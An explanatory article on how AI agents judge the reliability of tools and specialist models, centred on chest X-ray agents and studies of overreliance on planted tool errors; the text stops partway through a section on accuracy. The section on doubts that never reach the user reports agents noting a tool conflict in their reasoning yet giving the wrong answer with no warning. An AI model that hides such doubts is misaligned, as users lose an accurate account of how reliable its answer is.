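# How AI agents can track the reliability of their tools and decide when to trust or escalate

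## Agents, tools and specialist models: the background

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling other programs, known as tools. The language model, called the orchestrator, chooses the tools, reads their outputs and writes the final answer. Some tools are ordinary software, such as a calculator or a database. Others are specialist models, which are AI models trained for one narrow job, such as reading chest X-rays. Specialist models make mistakes, and a wrong output has the same form as a correct one. An orchestrator with several such tools therefore needs an estimate of how often each one is right and a rule for what to do when they disagree. Much of the direct evidence on this problem comes from chest X-ray agents, whose tools often contradict one another.

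### A single tool call

An orchestrator only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into tool calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting language models to outside software, illustrates the exchange with a weather service. The harness first fetches the list of available tools and adds their names, descriptions and input formats to the orchestrator's context, the text the model reads at every step. When the orchestrator needs the weather, it writes a short structured request with the tool's name, `get_weather`, and one argument, the location "New York". The harness sends the request to the server that hosts the tool. The server runs the tool and returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy) and an error flag, `isError`, set to false. The harness adds the text to the context. The orchestrator then reads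 the updated context and either calls another tool or answers the user.

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes agents of many designs as repeating this loop. One action produces an output from the current context, and a separate action adds that output to the context, until a stopping condition is met. Once a tool's output is in the context, it is text like any other, and later steps build on it whether or not it is true. Failures can therefore cascade through a chain of calls, as Zhao and colleagues note. An agent that calls several tools in parallel may have to reconcile conflicting outputs.

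### MedRAX and its tools

A concrete system makes this easier to follow. Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MedRAX*, built an agent for chest X-rays with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the orchestrator and a set of existing medical models as its tools. They did not retrain anything. The main tools are these:

- A classifier takes an X-ray and returns a probability for each of 18 conditions, such as pneumonia or effusion (fluid around the lung).
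- Two question-answering models, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, take an image and a question and return free text.
- A report generator writes the findings and the overall impression that a radiologist would normally write.
- Segmentation models outline organs, for instance the right lung.
- A phrase-grounding model, Maira-2, takes a phrase and returns the coordinates of a box around the matching part of the image.

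In Fallahpour and colleagues' worked example, a user asks MedRAX to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The orchestrator calls the classifier, which returns 95% for effusion and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The orchestrator picks the higher figure and calls the grounding model with the phrase "pleural effusion". The grounding model returns a box, another tool draws it on the image, and the orchestrator answers that the X-ray shows clear signs of pleural effusion. The calls fit together well, but the whole answer depends on the classifier's 95% figure, which no step tests.

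Fallahpour and colleagues also built ChestAgentBench, a test of 2,500 six-choice questions from 675 clinical cases. MedRAX answered 63.1% correctly and GPT-4o without tools 56.4%. Two of the specialist models inside MedRAX did much worse on their own, with CheXagent scoring 39.5% and LLaVA-Med 28.7%, where guessing would give about 17%. So MedRAX gained from consulting models that were, on average, weaker than GPT-4o, its orchestrator. But CheXagent alone beat MedRAX, 59.0% to 52.6%, on 380 questions from another benchmark, CheXbench, that require matching an image to the right text. MedRAX would probably have done better on those questions by accepting CheXagent's answers, but a single overall score for CheXagent would not show this.

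MedRAX is no longer the strongest system of its type. *X-Ragent* (2026) reports 71.7% on ChestAgentBench for a smaller agent trained to use tools. *RadAgent* (2026) applies the same combination of a general agent and specialist diagnostic tools to chest CT scans. But MedRAX remains the usual baseline, and later experiments often use its tool set.

Its orchestrator has very little information about those tools. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) observes that agents of this kind call tools and merge their outputs "based solely on their functional descriptions". *EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) prints the descriptions for six MedRAX tools. The classifier's entry lists the 18 conditions and states that a higher value means a higher likelihood, but it gives no error rate for any condition. Only two of the six entries contain a caution. According to the segmentation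 tool's entry, its area estimates are inaccurate unless the image came in DICOM, the standard medical file format. According to LLaVA-Med's entry, that tool "may not be as reliable for detailed chest X-ray analysis". The second caution is relevant to choosing between tools, but "not as reliable" could mean a gap of two percentage points or of thirty.

The Model Context Protocol has the same gap as MedRAX. Its tool definitions consist of a name, a description and an input format, plus optional items such as a title, icons, an output format and annotations about the tool's behaviour, but they have no field for accuracy. A developer could write an accuracy figure into the description, but it would be the supplier's own figure, and under the protocol, clients should already treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

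### Why specialist models differ from calculators and search engines

*MedRAX-2*, bowang-lab's successor to MedRAX, adds web search and a sandbox that runs Python code. One agent can now use three quite different kinds of tool, each of which produces wrong answers in a different way.

A working calculator returns the correct result for whatever expression it receives, so if the final answer is wrong, the orchestrator probably entered the wrong expression. *Tools Fail* (2024) distinguishes this case from that of a broken calculator, which returns a wrong number for the right expression. Broken calculators are rare in practice, and a developer can check for them with a few sums whose answers are known.

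A web search tool can work perfectly and still return a false statement, because the page it found is wrong or out of date. Li and colleagues group search engines with calculators as tools that behave stably and predictably, which seems too generous. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, point out that errors in the underlying sources can reach an agent as plausible search results. One advantage of search is that the results usually include a title and a web address, so the orchestrator can consider where a statement came from and look for a second source.

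A specialist model's answer is harder to check because it comes from patterns learned in training, with no page to open or sum to redo. Repeating the call rarely helps. According to Li and colleagues, MedRAX tools such as CheXagent and the report generator return the same output whenever they receive the same input. Yet the same model may read one patient's X-ray correctly and fail on the next. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that a tool is reliable within its intended scope, and traces the failures of medical tools to differences between patients and to biases from each tool's design and training data. It also finds that the tools often fail on different cases, which is a reason to consult several, though their answers will then sometimes conflict.

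### Outright failures and silent errors

When a server does not respond in time, the harness reports a timeout, so the orchestrator knows the call failed and can retry or try another server. A silent error, by contrast, is a wrong output in the normal format, with no error message. In the protocol above, `isError` is false but the content is wrong.

Ordinary software also produces silent errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions. The documentation misnames one filter, so the catalogue ignores it and returns the number of samples that meet the other condition, with a success code. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes of this sort to 15 public research services. Eleven services returned a success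 code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one request, and some counts were up to 691 times too large.

The harness can at least check a count for consistency. The number of samples that meet a condition and the number that do not must add up to the total, and the harness can test this with two extra queries. It cannot check a chest X-ray reading this way. The MedRAX classifier attaches a status to its output, "completed" or "failed", but "completed" means only that the code ran to the end, so a healthy lung that the model labels as pneumonia also gets that status.

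In *Meissa* (2026), which describes another medical agent that uses the MedRAX tools, the agent asked CheXagent about tension pneumothorax, a dangerous build-up of air in the chest, and CheXagent reported none. The agent also gave the phrase "tension pneumothorax" to the grounding model, which returned a location for it. *Meissa* attributes this to grounding tools returning a location for any phrase, whether or not the disease is present. That is somewhat overstated, since in another case from the same paper the grounding model returned an empty result for "fibrosis". Occasional empty results arguably make the problem worse, because they make a returned box look like a positive finding.

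*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much an explicit error message affects whether agents notice a tool fault. It tested six models, all released by the end of 2025, on 24 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, for 1,920 trials in total. In most trials the test software introduced one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. In others the call succeeded but the software altered the result, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with an altered result. The second figure overstates how well they detect altered results, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the software had introduced no fault. Yang and colleagues found that agents often carry a wrong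 output into their final answer even after questioning it.

### Three classifiers that disagree

When two tools give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. Conflict is therefore one of the few visible signs of a silent error, though it does not show which tool is at fault. Fallahpour and colleagues describe a case in which MedRAX correctly identified a chest tube although LLaVA-Med had suggested something else. They also report that the agent sometimes handles contradictory outputs poorly and lacks a robust way to quantify uncertainty.

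A small example with round numbers isolates the difficulty. An orchestrator has three classifiers, A, B and C, and each answers yes or no to the question whether a certain finding is present on an X-ray. The finding is present in half of all cases. For one new X-ray, the classifiers return the following:

| Classifier | Share of cases it gets right | Output for the new X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes |
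| B | 80% | no |
| C | 70% | no |

In this example, each classifier is as accurate on X-rays with the finding as on those without it. Among 1,000 X-rays, 500 of each kind, A correctly returns yes for 450 that show the finding and wrongly returns yes for 50 that do not. So 450 of its 500 yes outputs are correct, which is again 90%. Real classifiers are rarely equally accurate on both kinds, and the finding is rarely present in exactly half the cases. The example also doesn't specify whether A, B and C tend to fail on the same X-rays, which affects how much weight the agreement between B and C should carry.

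A majority vote gives no, but the best classifier gives yes. An orchestrator in MedRAX's position cannot set up the choice this way, because it has the third column of the table but not the second.

Three questions follow: what to record, how to combine the outputs, and when to stop trusting the result.

The percentages in the second column have to come from a track record, a stored history of each tool's past outputs and their scores. This record makes it possible to estimate a tool's reliability, the probability that its output is correct for a specified kind of case. Scoring is simple if someone later supplies the correct answer, called the ground truth, and much harder otherwise.

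To combine the outputs, the orchestrator must weigh one yes from a strong classifier against two noes from weaker ones. Reliance is how the orchestrator uses an output, which is separate from its estimate of the tool's reliability. It may accurately estimate that C is right 70% of the time and still copy C's answer into its report without checking it.

Even the best combination may leave too much doubt to act on. A confidence figure from the tool settles whether to act only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches the share of answers that prove correct. The orchestrator then has to choose between accepting the result, checking it further and handing over the decision. It defers when it lets a specialist model's answer replace its own, and it escalates when it passes the case to a person, or to a more expensive and more reliable system, instead of answering.

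## How readily agents believe their tools

An orchestrator is overreliant when it uses a tool's output more than the tool's reliability warrants. Researchers measure this by altering tool outputs and counting how often the altered content reaches the final answer. Because they introduce the errors themselves, they know which outputs are wrong, something nobody knows in ordinary use.

### A broken calculator

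In an early experiment, reported in *Tools Fail* (2024), researchers gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the same models achieved without a calculator.

A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong removed much of the problem for the weaker models. GPT-3.5, when it reasoned step by step, went from 46% to 81% correct, while GPT-4 went from 86% to 89%. Adding a confidence score to each result brought these two models no improvement over the disclaimer alone, even though the researchers computed the score from the difference between the wrong result and the right one, which a real tool could not do.

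Overreliance looked fairly easy to fix in these tests, where each model saw a single result next to a single question and the arithmetic was simple enough to redo. An agent partway through a longer task has neither advantage.

### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues tested agents that make the tool calls themselves. They ran 14 models with three tools and altered only the part of each output that bore on the answer:

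- Web search: agents answered 418 factual questions using search queries of their own. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, for instance, the results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Every search on the same question supported the same wrong answer.
- Sub-agent: this is a second language model to which the orchestrator delegates part of a task. Agents had to summarise papers and novels, and the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each without the source text. One main claim in each summary was false. The summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, described a design based on convolution instead of attention.
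- Code executor: agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running Python code. The test software made every number in the output between 1% and 100% too large, or too small by the same factor, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of planted errors that the agent repeats in its final answer, counting only errors that reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. If the error reaches the agent on 60 such questions and the agent repeats it on 30, the override rate is 50%.

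| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages over the 14 models. The adoption rate alone does not establish overreliance, because an agent that does not know a fact has good reason to accept what a search returns. The override rate is stronger evidence of overreliance, but it is not conclusive. An agent cannot know that its own answer was right, and switching may be sensible if several websites contradict what it remembers about a changing fact. Still, the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results.

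Trust in the code executor can be defended in a similar way. Python almost never multiplies two numbers wrongly, so an agent that trusts it will nearly always be right outside an experiment. But the same habit leads to many errors with a specialist model that is wrong one time in five.

Agents were much less likely to adopt implausible errors. When the search results contained an answer taken from an unrelated question, adoption fell to 12.6% of runs, though some agents still accepted "11" as the name of the German chancellor. In the arithmetic problems, agents adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of wrong sums but 57.1% of wrong logarithms, which are much harder to estimate in one's head. This is discouraging for chest X-ray agents, since a wrong reading usually looks as plausible as a correct one and the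 orchestrator cannot estimate the answer as it can with a sum.

Caution with one tool did not carry over to another. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong numbers from the code executor but 67.7% of the wrong answers from search. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% from the code executor and 23.9% from the sub-agent. A developer who has tested an orchestrator with one kind of tool therefore knows little about how it will treat another.

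Yang and colleagues also put 90 of the search questions to four larger models, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, all of which now have successors. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%, so none of the models came close to resisting the errors. The estimates are too rough to rank the models, because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

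The highest rates came from a task in which seven models answered four-choice questions about long documents that only a sub-agent had read. The sub-agent's report contained a false sentence supporting one of the wrong options. Adoption was 94.7% and override 91.9%. The override rate is less reliable because some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. A model guessing at random would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of such questions. This does not affect the adoption rate. Errors from two tools also compound. On 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools were wrong.

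An orchestrator that can examine the evidence itself seems to keep its correct answers more often. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that use vision tools to answer questions about images. It compared the answer an agent would have given just before a tool call with its answer just after. When the tool was wrong and the earlier answer was right, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). A vision-language model judged which tool outputs were wrong, so the count is approximate. This setting resembles MedRAX more than text search does, because GPT-4o can also look at the X-ray, but GPT-4o reads X-rays much less reliably than everyday photographs.

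### Doubts that never reach the user

When agents adopted a tool's error, their reasoning often noted that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning text that six models produced before their final answers, looking only at runs in which the model gave the planted wrong value as its answer. In the two Qwen models' runs with the code executor, between 88% and 96% of these texts mentioned a conflict or problem with the output, and between 64% and 73% contained the correct value.

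Some of those percentages overstate how much the models noticed, because a remark about rounding or formatting also counted as a conflict. The figures for GPT and Gemini are less informative because these models return only summaries of their reasoning, and for one Gemini model only 3 of 214 code runs had a readable summary. Stronger evidence is that in about two thirds of the Qwen runs, the model had the right answer in its own text and still preferred the tool's.

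Users rarely learned of the orchestrator's doubts. Of roughly 25,700 final answers that repeated a planted error from search or the code executor, 4.2% contained a warning that the tool's output might be unreliable. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned in about half of its search runs. Without it, the share drops to 1.5%. Users can therefore almost never tell from the final answer whether the orchestrator had doubts.

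At least for arithmetic, whether models adopted a wrong number also depended on how they received it. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong results as the output of a tool call, as a statement by the user, or as text under the heading "Context". The models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the code executor, 1.8% of those from the user and 3.8% of those under the heading. There was no such gap for search and the sub-agent, and the models adopted wrong search results slightly more often under the heading than through the tool.

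Models may treat executed code as especially authoritative, but the experiment does not fully isolate that effect. The prompt for the tool condition also told the model to use the tool to solve the problem, and a model that follows instructions will rely on the result. Under either explanation, a developer cannot test how an orchestrator handles a tool's errors by pasting those errors into a chat message.

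Studies disagree on whether longer reasoning helps agents catch tool errors. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen model adopted 57.7% of plausible search errors with its reasoning mode on and 75.7% with it off. Kraishan found that reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely than their non-reasoning counterparts to treat a tool fault as a problem, although they changed their next action more often. The two groups completed the tasks equally well after a fault. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote something about it, which may explain some of the disagreement, because a reasoning model that worked around a bad result without mentioning it would count as having missed it.

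### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest, which they tested on six models, was to add one instruction to the prompt. They told the model to compare the tool's output with what it already knew ("Compare"), to make one different follow-up check if the two conflicted ("Verify"), or to report conflicting evidence to the user ("Disclose").

| Added instruction | Adoption, web search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code executor |
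|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues prefer Verify because Compare reduced accuracy when the tools were working correctly, from 94.2% to 90.9% for search. Almost all of the loss in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It also received the planted search results far less often under Compare, so it probably answered many questions from memory instead of searching. Compare did not reduce search accuracy for the other five models, though it did lower the quality of summaries in the sub-agent task.

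The test was also hard for Verify, because every search on a question returned the same planted answer and a second search could only repeat the error. At best, the instruction could push the agent back towards its own memory. Checking should help more when the second source is independent of the first, though it requires extra calls.

General advice to be careful seems to do less. Kraishan added a line asking two models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was as expected. The share of altered results they detected barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. A disclaimer had a large effect in *Tools Fail*, which suggests that a general warning works when the model has one output to judge but has little effect in the middle of a longer task. However, Kraishan tested only one model family.

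In the experiment most relevant to track records, Yang and colleagues attached a reliability label to every search result and told the models to consider it. All the results still supported the planted answer. Mean adoption of that answer was 70.3% with the label "Low", 74.9% with "High", and 75.4% with no label and no instruction to consider one.

Comparing the Low and High labels isolates a model's response to the stated reliability, because the two conditions differ in only one word. On questions where both conditions could be compared, the gap in adoption rate was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 5.9. The drop from 75.4% without a label to 70.3% with Low doesn't isolate that response, because those conditions also differ in whether there is a label and whether the prompt mentions reliability. For GPT-OSS-20B, much of the drop came from having any label and instruction. Its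 adoption rate fell from 81.4% to 67.2% with Low, but it also fell to 74.6% with High and to 69.8% when the label merely named Wikipedia as the source.

That effect is real but very small. Numerical labels show this more clearly. A result marked 0.10 should hardly ever displace the answer a model would otherwise have given, yet models adopted such results 71.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% for results marked 0.95. None of the labels had a statistically reliable effect when the prompt did not tell the models to consider them.

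The labels were also arbitrary. Yang and colleagues assigned them by experimental condition, and the models saw no past results that could justify "Low" or "High". All the results for a question had the same label, so the agent could not use it to choose among them. A label that summarised a real history of errors might influence a model more, or it might have the same slight effect. The experiment did not test this, but it does show that an orchestrator may not use a reliability figure written next to an output.

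Changing the models themselves helped even less. Yang and colleagues trained three open models with standard methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates successful runs, reduced accuracy with correct search results in all three models. For GPT-OSS-20B it also raised adoption of planted errors by 12 points.
- Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to favour the one that resists the error, lowered adoption in all three. The largest drop was just under five points.
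- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers whether or not the search results were correct, left accuracy roughly unchanged and reduced adoption in only one model.

The training sets were small, with 327 pairs for the preference method, so larger ones might produce better results. None of these methods rewarded a model for choosing correctly between tools that return conflicting results, which is a separate line of work.

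Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations following a tool's output. Even among outputs the model had accepted, the classifier separated correct from altered ones almost perfectly, so the activations differed in a way the model's answers did not reflect. They then tried steering, which changes the activations while the model generates text, and pushed them in the direction associated with altered outputs. Mild steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong outputs from 23% to 29%. It also reduced Gemma-4-31B's adoption, from 28% to 25%, but accuracy fell from 17% to 7% because the model replaced the tool's wrong answers with wrong answers of its own. Strong steering reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 100% to 10% even when the tool was right.

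Agents also sometimes ignore tools that are correct, and teaching them to distrust every tool would cause more of these errors. Soni's *ToolFailBench* includes 750 tasks in which the tool's output is correct by design and contradicts something the model is likely to assume. The typical model ignored the tool in 12.2% of finance tasks, where it might hold on to an old share price, and in 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks. Agents should rely more on tools that are more reliable, and their weak response to the labels shows that current models are far from doing this.

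### One wrong output among honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports much better results. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several pages. They replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue from that point. Across 3,175 such runs with three models, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged.

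In most of these recoveries, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier output had been wrong. These silent recoveries made up 54.8% of judged runs, or about five in eight of the successful ones. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or clearly irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, compared with 71–78% for Llama-3.3-70B.

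The gap between 87.5% recovery here and 68.0% adoption in Yang and colleagues' search test comes mainly from differences in design. Here only one output was wrong and every later call returned genuine results, so an agent that kept searching would find the correct information. In Yang and colleagues' test, further searching produced more of the same error. The agents here had also just shown they could answer these questions with working tools.

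Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested both situations with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, again on HotpotQA. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 44.8 with accurate search results and 22.3 with no results. When every result was wrong but on a related topic, it scored 9.5, worse than with no search tool at all. When an early result was wrong and later ones were accurate, it scored 39.1. GPT-4o also coped well with a single wrong result at the start, but its score fell from 65.8 to 2.8 when all the results were wrong, compared with 52.7 when it had no results.

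For a chest X-ray agent, relying on one specialist model resembles the case of persistent error, because calling CheXagent again only returns the same answer. Adding a second model that tends to fail on different images can serve the same purpose as the accurate later call. But on any one X-ray, the agent does not know which model is correct. The HotpotQA agents had an easier task because all their later evidence pointed the same way.

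If the agent silently works around a wrong output, a log built from the agent's comments will have no entry for the error, and the tool will look more reliable than it is.

### Can a model read a track record?

None of the remedies so far gave the orchestrator a history of its tools. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models that had a history of their sources, though the sources were other language models, called peers, rather than tools. Before answering a question, the model saw each peer's answer to it and a history, usually five rounds long, of earlier questions and the peers' answers. The history didn't show which answers were correct, so the model had to work out which peers had been right.

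Zhou and colleagues began with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and trained two small models by rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy rose well above what the models achieved alone. To test whether the models used the peers' history, they then swapped the peers' roles for the final question only, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done badly. Yet when the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming problems. The training had taught the models to use the peers' current answers and largely ignore their track records.

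Zhou and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues in the current answers. A model that checked the peers' reasoning and found the sound argument would also do well after the swap, but another of their tests counts against this explanation. When both peers were wrong on the final question, Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 48.7%, and to 5.4% if the peers gave answers without reasoning. A version of the same model trained without peers had scored 64.9% working alone.

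The proposed remedy splits the work into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. The model cannot skip the history, because the first stage gives it nothing else to read. Even without training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B from 50.0% to 75.7% on programming problems when the peers gave bare answers.

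Training then added more, as long as it rewarded the right thing. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5-3B when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two stages, plus a reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% |
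| One stage, plus a reward for naming the reliable peer | 62.2% | 55.4% |

The last row shows why the separation matters. When the model saw everything at once, it learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers and earned the reward without using the history.

Larger models could identify the most reliable source without training. In tests with four peers, frontier models of the time named the most reliable one more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They also used this information when answering questions. With one peer that was always right and three that gave subtly wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% on a general knowledge test when it saw only the current answers, and 97.8% when it first profiled the peers from their history. Its accuracy fell by more than 40% when Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles, which shows that the model was relying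 on the peers' history even when that history no longer applied.

The gains were much smaller when the peers were ordinary models of different strengths. GPT-5.2 went from 85.6% to 86.7% on the same test, a gain of one question out of 90, and Gemini 3 Pro got slightly worse. Strong models also have less to gain from a peer with no extra knowledge than from a specialist model, which may well have knowledge the orchestrator lacks.

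Current models can therefore read a track record, at least when they have to do it as a separate step and the record is clear-cut. Five rounds were enough here because one peer was nearly always right and the others were much worse. The three classifiers from the earlier example are much closer in accuracy. If A is right 90% of the time and C 70%, and their errors are independent, then over five cases C will do at least as well as A about a third of the time. An orchestrator that read such a short history perfectly would still often fail to see that A is better.

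## What it means for a tool to be reliable

Reliability, the probability that a tool's output is correct for a stated kind of case, can be written as a formula. For a tool T and a class of cases S,

R(T, S) = Pr(the output of T is correct, given that the case belongs to S).

To use the formula, a developer has to specify the tool, the class of cases, and the test for correctness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly asks that any reliability claim about an AI system include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

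Philosophers have studied the same quantity in reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if the process behind it produces mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes between frequency, the share of true beliefs the process has actually produced, and propensity, which also covers situations that could have arisen but did not. A track record contains frequencies, but an orchestrator looking at a new X-ray needs the propensity. The record is a good guide to it only if the new case resembles the old ones.

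Whether a tool's output counts as correct depends on how the orchestrator will use it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) planted 167 wrong values in recorded e-commerce workflows, such as product recommendation. In one case, the planted value for average watch time was 77 seconds instead of 64, but both were above the workflow's threshold of 60, so the result was the same. A language model acting as judge found that 146 of the 167 errors would change the result. A record of the tool's reliability would therefore count 167 errors if it scored values but 146 if it scored results. Either test is defensible, but a developer cannot compare two tools whose records use different tests.

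### Availability, correct use, inspectability and confidence

Availability is the share of calls that return any result. Some evaluation frameworks call this reliability. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) measures tool reliability by how often errors occur and how well the tools recover. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists separate scores for choosing the right tool, passing correct arguments and completing the call. An agent could score perfectly on all three while using a specialist model that misreads every X-ray, because none of them measures whether the tool's output is correct.

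The difference affects results, as an experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues shows. They gave ten models the history of a half-finished workflow, ending in a tool result that was correct, silently wrong or an obvious failure such as an error message. Each model then continued freely and would get the correct value if it called the same tool again.

| Last tool result | Tasks completed (range over ten models) |
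|---|---|
| Correct | 71.6–82.7% |
| Obvious failure | 50.7–56.4% |
| Silent error | 27.7–40.3% |

Every model did better after an obvious failure than after a silent error. But a tool that is silently wrong in 10% of calls would rank higher in an availability log than one that crashes in 10% of calls and is otherwise right.

An agent can get a wrong result from an accurate tool by choosing it for the wrong job or giving it the wrong input. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) calls the agent's skill at using tools "tool-use accuracy" and the tool's own correctness and stability "intrinsic tool accuracy". Most research measures the agent's skill. Yang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks assume the tools return reliable results. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool-use reliability" for tests of whether agents call tools correctly.

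Dang and colleagues built OpenTools, a shared library that records each tool's version and test results. They gave the same agents either 42 tools from OpenTools or an existing set of 13. Average scores over 15 benchmarks were 5% to 22% higher, in relative terms, with the OpenTools set. They present this as evidence that intrinsic accuracy matters, but the larger set also covers more jobs. One agent's score on a set of algorithmic puzzles rose from 39.7% to 77.1%, probably in part because OpenTools includes specialised tools such as maze solvers. The same agent's score on hard science questions rose only from 35.7% to 39.2%.

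To divide errors between agent and tool, a developer also has to decide where the tool ends. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 scientific resources that agents reach through two layers of software, the resource's own programming interface (API) and a wrapper that connects it to the agent. They confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. For example, one database's website shows which organism a biological model describes, but its API returns a blank. An orchestrator sees only the combined output of the resource, API and wrapper, so its track record should score them together, although an engineer repairing a fault needs a score for each layer.

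A tool is inspectable if a person can see how its output arose. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *It's LIT!*, treat this as something for an agent to optimise. They assign each tool a cost with three components: how robustly it performs across inputs, how hard it is to debug and how complex its arguments are. A prompt lists the costs and tells the model to draft several solutions and carry out the cheapest, without sacrificing accuracy. These are four of the costs, where lower is better:

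| Tool | Robustness | Debugging | Arguments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| BERT (a neural text classifier) | 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| General language model | 1 | 15 | 14 | 30 |

Zhang, Guo and colleagues chose these numbers by hand. The robustness score is the closest of the three to reliability, and the language model does better on it than logistic regression. The language model's total cost is still over four times as high, because its mistakes are hard to trace. Although "Reliability-Optimized" appears in the paper's subtitle, the cost mostly measures inspectability.

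They tested the method with five models on 1,300 questions of 13 types. The cost fell or stayed level in 61 of the 65 combinations of model and question type, and performance improved or stayed level in 48. On questions of medium difficulty, average performance fell slightly for all five models. In one example, the method replaced a standard forecasting model with a few lines of code that reused past averages. Both forecasts were close to useless, but a person reading the code could see why. Being able to inspect a tool helps people find and fix its errors, but the tool can still be wrong most of the time.

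Some tools give a confidence score with each output, such as the 95% for effusion in the MedRAX example. The tool itself produces that score, whereas reliability is measured by comparing outputs with the ground truth. A classifier that gave 95% confidence for every answer but was right 70% of the time would have a reliability of 70%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly, to cover the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of a whole agent. They deliberately keep all four separate from accuracy. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. A specialist model that repeats the same misreading on every call would also score 1.

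### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A yes-or-no classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and an overall accuracy figure combines them. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the classifier labels yes. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that it labels no. Classifier A scores 90% on both.

Half of the X-rays in the earlier example showed the finding, but in ordinary screening only 5% may show it. The table shows classifier A's results for 1,000 X-rays in each setting.

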